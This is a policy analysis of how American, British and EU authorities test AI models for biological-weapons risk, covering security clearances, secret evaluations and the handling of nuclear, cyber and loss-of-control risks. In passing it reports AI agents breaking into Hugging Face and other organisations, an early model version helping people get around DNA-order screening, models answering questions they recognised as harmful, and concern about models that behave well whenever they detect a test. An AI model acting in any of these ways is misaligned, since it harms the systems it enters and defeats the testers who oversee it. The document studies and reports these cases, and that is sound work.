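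The AI Office can check for itself whether a company followed the agreed steps, but it depends on SecureBio and its partners, or on national scientists whom the Commission cannot command, to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help to make a weapon. A better test of the Office's ability would be a case in which it examined a model for CBRN risk and disagreed with the developer. By early December 2026, public accounts of enforcement described only requests for information.

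## Who may see weapons knowledge, and what that does to government testing

Officials at the European AI Office cannot judge on their own whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon. American and British testers can call on more expertise, but the people who know most about biological weapons are not free to discuss what they know, even with colleagues in another department.

A tester who asks a chatbot about dangerous biology usually gets a fluent page of text. If the text is accurate, the developer may need to add safeguards or delay the release, while inaccurate text would mostly waste an attacker's time. A computer scientist could not tell whether the text is accurate. In its 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, Britain's AI Security Institute therefore sought a virologist who could separate scientifically meaningful answers from "merely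 plausible-sounding" ones.

An ordinary biologist can spot many of the wrong answers. SecureBio and RAND spotted wrong answers in transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This presumably required laboratory experience but no secret information, since the trial used harmless materials.

It is harder to say whether a chatbot's correct answer would help an attacker. A textbook fact adds nothing to what an attacker can already find, but the solution to a problem that once defeated a weapons programme might help a great deal. The people who know where past programmes got stuck are mostly government scientists and intelligence analysts, and the law forbids them to disclose it. Publishing the answers that worried them would also help attackers. A complete marking scheme could even be more useful to an attacker than the chatbot, because the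 chatbot makes mistakes.

Companies faced this difficulty early. In 2024 Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, told FedScoop that the developers of leading models all wanted to do a good job on such threats but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

### From journals to nuclear secrets

Most biological knowledge is public. Since 1985 American policy has been to leave basic research open unless officials formally classify it, and the open literature includes some alarming work. In 2017, according to CSIS, two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. They wanted better vaccines and cancer treatments, but other scientists worried that someone could recreate smallpox the same way. Testers can use public science freely and show how they reached their results.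 But a chatbot was probably trained on the same papers, so a good score may only mean that it can repeat them.

Some material is sensitive although no government has classified it, such as a laboratory's security plan, an AI company's unpublished test results and the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge. The owner decides who may see it, usually through a contract. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts that SecureBio sorted by who should get an answer from a chatbot. SecureBio suggests that everyone should have access to harmless biology, verified researchers should have access to riskier topics, and a narrow set of the most dangerous topics should stay restricted.

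Testers also have a reason unrelated to weapons for keeping questions secret. If a test circulates widely, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well without being able to do much. Scale AI, which makes tests for AI models, worked with CAISI on 600 chemistry questions and kept them unpublished for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models got about 67 percent right. They often recognised that a question could serve harmful ends and answered it anyway.

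Classified information is material that officials judge would damage national security if released. In biology it probably includes records of the American weapons programme, which employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War and ended in 1969. It probably also includes intelligence about other countries and terrorist groups, and details of weaknesses in vaccines and detectors. To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance and a reason to see that particular file.

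Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They usually cannot classify a dangerous discovery made in a university or an AI company's laboratory. The government may therefore keep a failed experiment from 1965 secret even though a journal published a more dangerous result last year.

In the United States, nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act kept a category called Restricted Data, which Congress had created in 1946. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Information belongs to the category from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government has argued that this applies to private citizens' work too, though the courts have never settled the question. If it does, a chatbot might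 produce Restricted Data without access to any secret document.

The Act also puts one department, Energy, in charge of Restricted Data. Congress has passed no similar law for biology, so a chatbot's answer about a pathogen has no special legal status, and no department has an automatic right to examine it.

### The American division of labour

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, from October 2024, divided the testing of AI models largely by whether it required classified knowledge. The Commerce Department's testers would lead voluntary, unclassified tests, including those for biological and chemical weapons. Other agencies would run the classified tests and share their results with Commerce within 30 days. If a model was found to be seriously dangerous, Commerce would tell the developer.

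Some agencies were readier than others to run classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, had 120 days to prepare classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department had the same time to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks. For biological and chemical weapons, Biden asked the agencies only to draw up a roadmap for future classified tests, due after 210 days. The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities. Homeland Security would advise on whether a proposed test was feasible and what its results meant.

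Biden wanted the roadmap to cover the scale and priority of the tests and the protection of classified material. The agencies also had to work out how to stop others from mistaking the tests for weapons development, which the 1972 treaty bans for biological weapons. A foreign government might reasonably be suspicious of a secret project in which weapons scientists studied how AI could help make a pathogen more harmful, just as American officials would take notice if China ran one.

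The deadlines fell on 22 May and 21 July 2025, after Biden had left office. It is unclear from public documents whether the agencies produced the roadmap or started the pilot.

The interagency TRAINS taskforce has been more visible. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Commerce Department's testers chair it, and its members contribute experts and equipment, design tests together, assess risks and try to get models to give dangerous help. The founding members NIST named included the NSA, the Pentagon's office for data and AI, and the federal agency for computer security, but no specialised biodefence office. Biologists could still take part through the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies.

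That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can find knowledge that safeguards would keep out of a model's answers. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many concerned biology.

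President Trump expanded secret testing in June 2026, but for hacking rather than biological risk. He ordered officials to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The NSA runs the process. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it significant that an intelligence agency leads the evaluation of commercial AI.

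Many official lists of AI dangers put biology near the top, but both presidents set firmer arrangements for secret tests of AI hacking than for biology, most likely for practical reasons. The NSA already employed hackers, and a hacking test can run entirely on a computer. A secret biology test needs virologists with clearances, and even they may not know whether an answer would work without trying it in a laboratory.

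### Cleared scientists on the payroll

Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own security-cleared staff. Its virologist must pass Security Check (SC), which normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting (DV), a more intrusive process that typically requires about ten. The institute sponsors candidates who have neither clearance. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a specialist in biological design tools, must meet the same conditions.

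A third new employee would manage joint technical work with Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Ministry of Defence. The job, described in the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, covers data sharing and working out what access to classified computers the team needs. At least some of these arrangements were evidently unfinished in summer 2026.

The advantage of this approach is that the same person can read secret files and question a chatbot. In the United States, those tasks may fall to people in different agencies, and the tester may get only a summary of what the weapons scientist thinks.

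Few candidates qualify, because the institute wants a virologist who understands AI well enough to work with its engineers, can handle secrets and has lived in Britain for about a decade. The residence requirement alone would probably rule out even a brilliant virologist who arrived from Singapore in 2023. The job notices show whom the institute wanted in 2026, not whom it employed when ministers first took up the risk.

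Security clearance is less useful for testing biological design tools, because classified files contain no results to check against when a tool proposes a protein that has never existed. The institute wants its specialist to compare a tool's predictions with laboratory results, sometimes through outside laboratories.

### Borrowed secrets in Brussels

The European Union also classifies information, in four levels from restricted to top secret. Under security rules the Commission adopted in 2015, officials need an authorisation to see the more sensitive material, which depends on vetting by a national government. A government that supplies a secret keeps control of it, and the Commission cannot pass it on without that government's permission.

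Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The French government could therefore choose whether to let its weapons scientists help the AI Office judge a chatbot's answers. The Commission can also take national experts on loan, but a scientist from a defence laboratory would still have to obey the secrecy laws at home.

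Hiring contractors does not remove the difficulty for the AI Office. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American organisations, and the 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information does not oblige either to share any.

Under the EU code of practice, companies can use stand-in tests in place of classified material. Testers pick questions they can safely handle, hoping that a model's score on them will predict its score on the secret ones. Only someone who has seen both sets of questions can judge how well this works. The AI Office could end up relying on a stand-in that American or British scientists consider poor, while those scientists are not free to explain why.

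### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators test models without belonging to the company or the government. SecureBio is the most prominent in biology, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later. Updated versions arrived on 6 November, the final report followed on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

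SecureBio tested several versions. Some had all the safeguards that customers would encounter, one lacked the separate filters that block dangerous biology, and another had no biological safeguards. The scores for biological knowledge were high but close to those of earlier models. More importantly, with the separate filters switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request for help in getting round the checks on DNA orders, but an early version of the new one refused only 2.1 percent.

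Sometimes the new model swapped a dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio did not score this as safe, because the same help could be applied to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone had got past the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

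This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model before its release. But SecureBio had 15 working days between first access and its final report, and only six with the updated versions. Under the EU code, 20 working days are appropriate for most tests.

SecureBio chose its own methods in this case, but it does not think outside evaluators can count on being allowed to do so. It complains that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope, and that nothing obliges companies to act on the findings. It wants the US to require independent biological tests of any model the government buys, and to protect companies from some lawsuits if they submit models early and fix what testers find. Such a rule would benefit SecureBio's business.

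A few organisations do much of this work. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI and holds contracts connected with both CAISI and the AI Office. According to its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio also briefed CAISI's staff and a committee that advises on American export controls.

RAND has long done research for the Defense Department, so some of its staff hold clearances and can see material that most outside evaluators cannot. It also employs Steph Guerra, formerly of NIST. She can draw on her government experience but presumably still has to keep the secrets she learned, so her knowledge may influence RAND's conclusions without appearing in the reasons it gives.

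### Results that nobody outside can check

In August 2026 the White House finalised the voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government early access to their most advanced models. The terms are secret, and neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public did not learn whether the model had passed, or whether the test was one that a model could pass or fail.

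Trump's order concerned hacking, so the reviewers may not have looked at biology, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the terms.

CAISI became less open at about the same time. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent director, and two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials there might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president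 could bring the centre more influence and money.

If CAISI reported nothing alarming about a model, secrecy would prevent the public from knowing whether the model was safe, the test was weak or somebody had removed the bad news. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

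Officials have a better excuse for secrecy in biology than in most subjects, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. SecureBio described a serious fault in OpenAI's safeguards, and its repair, without revealing how to get a dangerous DNA order past a supplier. Governments could likewise publish which model versions they tested, how long they had to test them, what kind of problem they found and whether the company fixed it, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

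Without public standards, decisions can also look arbitrary. SecureBio recounts that the Commerce Department was worried about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. The immediate concern was hacking. In a similar scare over biology, the public would have even less information with which to judge the government's decision.

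### Better tests or a bigger priority

Access to weapons knowledge explains little about why the three governments made AI biological risk a priority. In all three, leaders named the danger before they publicly arranged for weapons experts to help test for it. Britain is the least clear case, because the head of GCHQ sat on the Taskforce's board and may have seen intelligence that made her colleagues take the danger more seriously.

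The closeness version of the readiness explanation suggests that access to weapons knowledge should explain more about the quality of the tests. By that reasoning, Britain's testers should be best placed to judge a worrying answer from a model, and the AI Office's worst placed. American testers have the largest store of secrets within reach but the least money to use it. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

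Outsiders cannot confirm this ranking because the results that would settle it are secret. Clearance may also matter less than it seems. SecureBio found the fault in OpenAI's model with its own tests, and its public account mentions no classified material. The quality of a test also depends on time, access to versions without safeguards and whether the developer listens, and a clearance guarantees none of these.

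Clearance probably matters most at the last step, when somebody judges how much a correct answer would help a weapon-maker. Governments could test this by giving the same chatbot answers to weapons scientists with clearances and to university biologists without them, and counting how often the two groups disagreed about the danger. They could publish that figure without revealing any of the answers. If the groups nearly always agreed, the AI Office could rely on its contractors with more confidence, and Britain could hire the virologist from Singapore. If they often disagreed, private evaluators would be missing dangers or raising false alarms, and European regulators could not reliably tell which.

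## Whether cyber, nuclear and loss-of-control risks followed the same pattern

It is hard to tell from only three governments whether readiness, contacts or evidence made AI biological risk prominent. But each government also faced other AI risks in the same years, under the same ministers and laws. Comparing how one government treated different risks avoids many of the differences between Washington, London and Brussels.

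If existing institutions determine how prominent an AI risk becomes, nuclear weapons should rank very high, cyber risk should rank first wherever a government had a strong cyber agency, and loss of control should rank low everywhere, because no security body was responsible for it in 2022.

| Risk | United States, 2022 | United Kingdom, 2022 | European Union's own bodies, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
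| Nuclear | National Nuclear Security Administration; weapons laboratories | Atomic Weapons Establishment | Inspectors of civil nuclear material |
| Cyber | National Security Agency (NSA); Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | ENISA, an advisory agency |
| Biological weapons | Army, Homeland Security and Energy Department laboratories | Porton Down | No weapons laboratory |
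| Loss of control | None | None | None |

### Nuclear risk

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, had a budget of roughly $20 billion in 2022, far more than all federal biodefence spending. Nuclear weapons also had their own secrecy law and one department in charge of it.

Nuclear risk has a small place in general AI policy. In July 2023, seven companies accepted a list of dangers at the White House that included biological, chemical and radiological weapons but not nuclear ones. The Commerce Department's 2025 instructions to its testers also left out nuclear weapons, and the section of President Biden's AI order on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats was mostly about biology. Britain's AI Security Institute has a chemical and biological team, but none of its six research areas is specifically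 nuclear. EU AI policy mentions nuclear risk mainly as one of the CBRN threats, although the Commission has inspected civil nuclear material for decades and has no comparable power over pathogens.

Officials did more about nuclear risk in private. Biden's 2024 memorandum set an earlier deadline for secret tests of AI models for nuclear risks than for biological ones. NNSA staff had begun working with Anthropic that April, and spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the company's Claude models. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones.

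The NNSA and Anthropic had to build the classifier without seeing each other's secrets. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones using examples from the NNSA. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

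Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier could make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts and still raise false alarms on 3 percent of harmless prompts in real use. Most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear power or nuclear policy are presumably harmless, so even a low error rate could mean that most alarms are false. After Anthropic began using the classifier, it flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified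 them as harmless.

The NNSA shared a list of danger signs without sharing weapon designs, which is a practical answer to the secrecy problem that biology testers face. This was easier because one department was in charge. A company that wanted a similar list for pathogens might have to approach several agencies.

The obvious explanation for nuclear risk's low profile is that AI adds little to it. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few governments can produce and which guards and inspectors watch closely. A chatbot can explain the physics but cannot supply the material. By contrast, someone with a small sample of a pathogen can grow more, and laboratories order synthetic DNA by post. On this reading, officials were sensible to worry less about nuclear weapons, despite the NNSA's size.

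That reading is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the readiness explanation. It implies that officials asked how much AI would add to a danger, whereas under the readiness explanation they notice the risks they already have staff and forms for. The explanation could be narrowed to the claim that institutions influence how well a government handles a risk after noticing it. The Energy Department's early deadline and the classifier both support that claim.

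Nuclear risk is easier to reconcile with the other explanations. Amodei and the biosecurity groups that went to Congress talked mainly about biology, so we would expect diffusion to have spread concern about biology further than concern about nuclear risk. No one published an alarming nuclear test result either. Anthropic reported how well its classifier worked, but not how much its models had helped the NNSA's testers.

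### Cyber risk before the intrusions

All three governments had cyber agencies in 2022, two of them very strong. Cyber risk was prominent from the start, but governments usually treated it as a top concern alongside biological risk. The Bletchley Declaration paired the two, and Britain put chemical and biological weapons ahead of cyberattacks when it renamed its institute in February 2025. The EU code gives cyber and biological risks equal standing.

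The American record fits the readiness explanation better. Security flaws in AI systems, a subject that cyber agencies already understood, were the most common AI risk in the federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted.

Britain's cyber agencies were also involved early in AI research. In November 2024 ministers announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million of initial funding, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*. Its partners included GCHQ, the NCSC, the AI Safety Institute and Dstl, so the institute and Dstl were publicly linked through a cyber project three months before ministers announced that the two would work together on the risks of advanced AI.

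Larger sums followed, though some had little to do with AI. In January 2026 the UK government allocated £210 million to a plan for making online public services more secure (Help Net Security, *UK announces grand plan to secure online public services*, 2026). The plan is ordinary cyber security rather than a response to AI, and it included a new Government Cyber Unit, which sets rules for departments and helps them recover from attacks.

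Attention to AI's hacking abilities rose sharply in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that people and automated tools had missed for over two decades. The UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, told a conference that the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos (UK Government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). He and the technology secretary had already written to businesses urging them to improve their defences. Jarvis also called on AI companies to help build a "national cyber shield" (Computer Weekly, *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*). On the day of the speech, the government promised another £90 million for cyber resilience over three years (UK Government, 2026).

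At the same time, the American agencies CISA and the NSA, with their allies in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, published guidance on AI agents, which advised organisations not to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. The White House's cyber director sent technology companies questions about AI, and some companies were reluctant to share sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

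### After the intrusions

All of this happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The intrusions made the danger much more concrete. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and one agent got into an Australian government website, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). Narayan, the British AI minister, called a breach of the country's defences by AI agents "likely, if not inevitable". On 22 October governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

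Two days later the British government announced a package of about £600 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP story, linked the package to growing worries about cyber risk, but biology received the largest share, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The £40 million unit in the table comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which covers the Budget that followed on 28 October.

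| Purpose | Amount | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, monitoring and treatments | £165 million | Biology |
| National Cyber Shield (£60 million) and a centre for finding software weaknesses (£70 million) | £130 million | Cyber |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents | £40 million | Loss of control |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | All of these |

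Ministers gave biology £35 million more than cyber if the agent unit counts as a response to loss of control, but £5 million less if it counts as cyber security. Professional Security reports £154 million for cyber defences instead of £130 million, probably because the Budget included something that the earlier announcement left out. Ministers therefore seem to have given the two risks similar amounts of new money, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computers and nobody had reported an AI-assisted biological attack.

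The intrusions don't explain all of the £130 million either. At least £60 million of it was for the shield, which Jarvis had proposed in April, before the intrusions. The summer's events may have made it easier for ministers to find the money.

In a speech that month, McCallum likewise said that AI was "already supercharging" the contest between hackers and defenders, but ranked bioweapons first among its misuses. He did so even though Britain had one of the strongest cyber agencies of any government.

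In 2026, Mythos pushed cyber to the top of the American AI agenda, and President Trump's secret testing arrangement concerned hacking. The EU's rules had ranked cyber equally with biology, but the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers dealt partly with computer security.

The NSA and NCSC existed throughout, so they cannot explain why cyber risk rose when it did. Mythos and the intrusions explain the timing much better. Institutions do help to explain how quickly governments could act. British officials used AI in internal exercises to find and fix more than 400 flaws in public sector software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. They had the systems, the staff and a routine for repairing software. Governments have no equally quick way to repair a country's weaknesses against an engineered virus.

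The growth in attention to cyber risk does not mean that attention to biological risk has declined. The same package provided the cyber money and the AI Biosecurity Lab, and in Washington the Hugging Face attack seems to have raised concern about both risks. Cyberattacks happen every day, so officials have incidents to count and respond to, whereas the case for attention to biological risk rests on a catastrophe that has not happened.

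### Loss of control

If the readiness explanation is right, we would expect officials to have neglected the risk of losing control of AI. The American documents roughly fit this, since few of those Hung and colleagues counted mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

Britain and the EU took up loss-of-control risk much earlier than the explanation predicts. It was one of the two dangers on the agenda for the 2023 Bletchley summit. The EU code requires companies to assess it, according to CSET. In October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, The Independent reported. He wanted MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to start thinking about systems that might evade control. A year later he called this "the alignment problem", the term researchers use, and said it was getting serious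 attention inside MI5, according to LBC.

Diffusion explains British and EU attention to loss-of-control risk better than readiness does, because much of the network that supplied Britain's early testers and some of the EU code's drafters cared most about that risk. The weaker American record is harder to explain by diffusion, because the same network had fellows and grants in Washington. One possible reason is that advocates there chose to lead with biological risk, as Amodei did.

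Loss of control was arguably easy to include. A security service can think about a problem without hiring many people, and the Commission can add a line to the EU code with little effort. Until 2026 the risk was prominent mainly in documents and research, and the public record contains few large spending commitments or legal duties outside the EU.

That changed after the intrusions, and officials turned mainly to cyber institutions. Narayan said on 12 October that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the department for digital policy would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, partly through reports of serious incidents and near misses. Australia's government also wants AI companies to report rogue agents to its signals intelligence agency, according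 to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Trump chose a voluntary accord with the companies and rejected new federal rules.

Cyber agencies had already started to address loss of control. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists behaviour among the five kinds of risk that American and allied agencies identified that spring, along with permissions and design. Agents that act against their operators' wishes thus became a problem for security managers to monitor.

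This is close to what Allison would have predicted. It is also reasonable, because the agents of 2026 did break into computers and the NCSC knows how to respond to that. The worry is that an incident form can record when an agent entered a server but has no obvious place for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, or for McCallum's fear of an opponent that can out-think people.

The cyber bill also gave ministers a way to seek legal powers over AI companies. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give the AI Security Institute powers in law. The Hugging Face attack was part of the case for them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers had another reason to want such powers, because the institute's access to models depended on other people's permission. TechRadar reported that Trump had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share their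 latest models with British testers until American testing was complete. The institute had resumed its tests by 12 October.

In mid-October the British government proposed its own clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. Ministers could also apply the law to a foreign developer if a British energy company used its model, by treating the developer as a critical supplier. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that Britain relies too heavily on American companies to risk discouraging them. She cites research finding that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU.

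British ministers had worried publicly about AI and bioweapons for three years without asking for powers like these. They proposed them three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is strong evidence that incidents can prompt governments to act when warnings do not. But ministers also had a cyber bill before Parliament that they could amend, and no such bill on biosecurity. If the clause becomes law and is as broad as Smith describes, a cybersecurity law may give the institute's biologists their first legal right to test a model.
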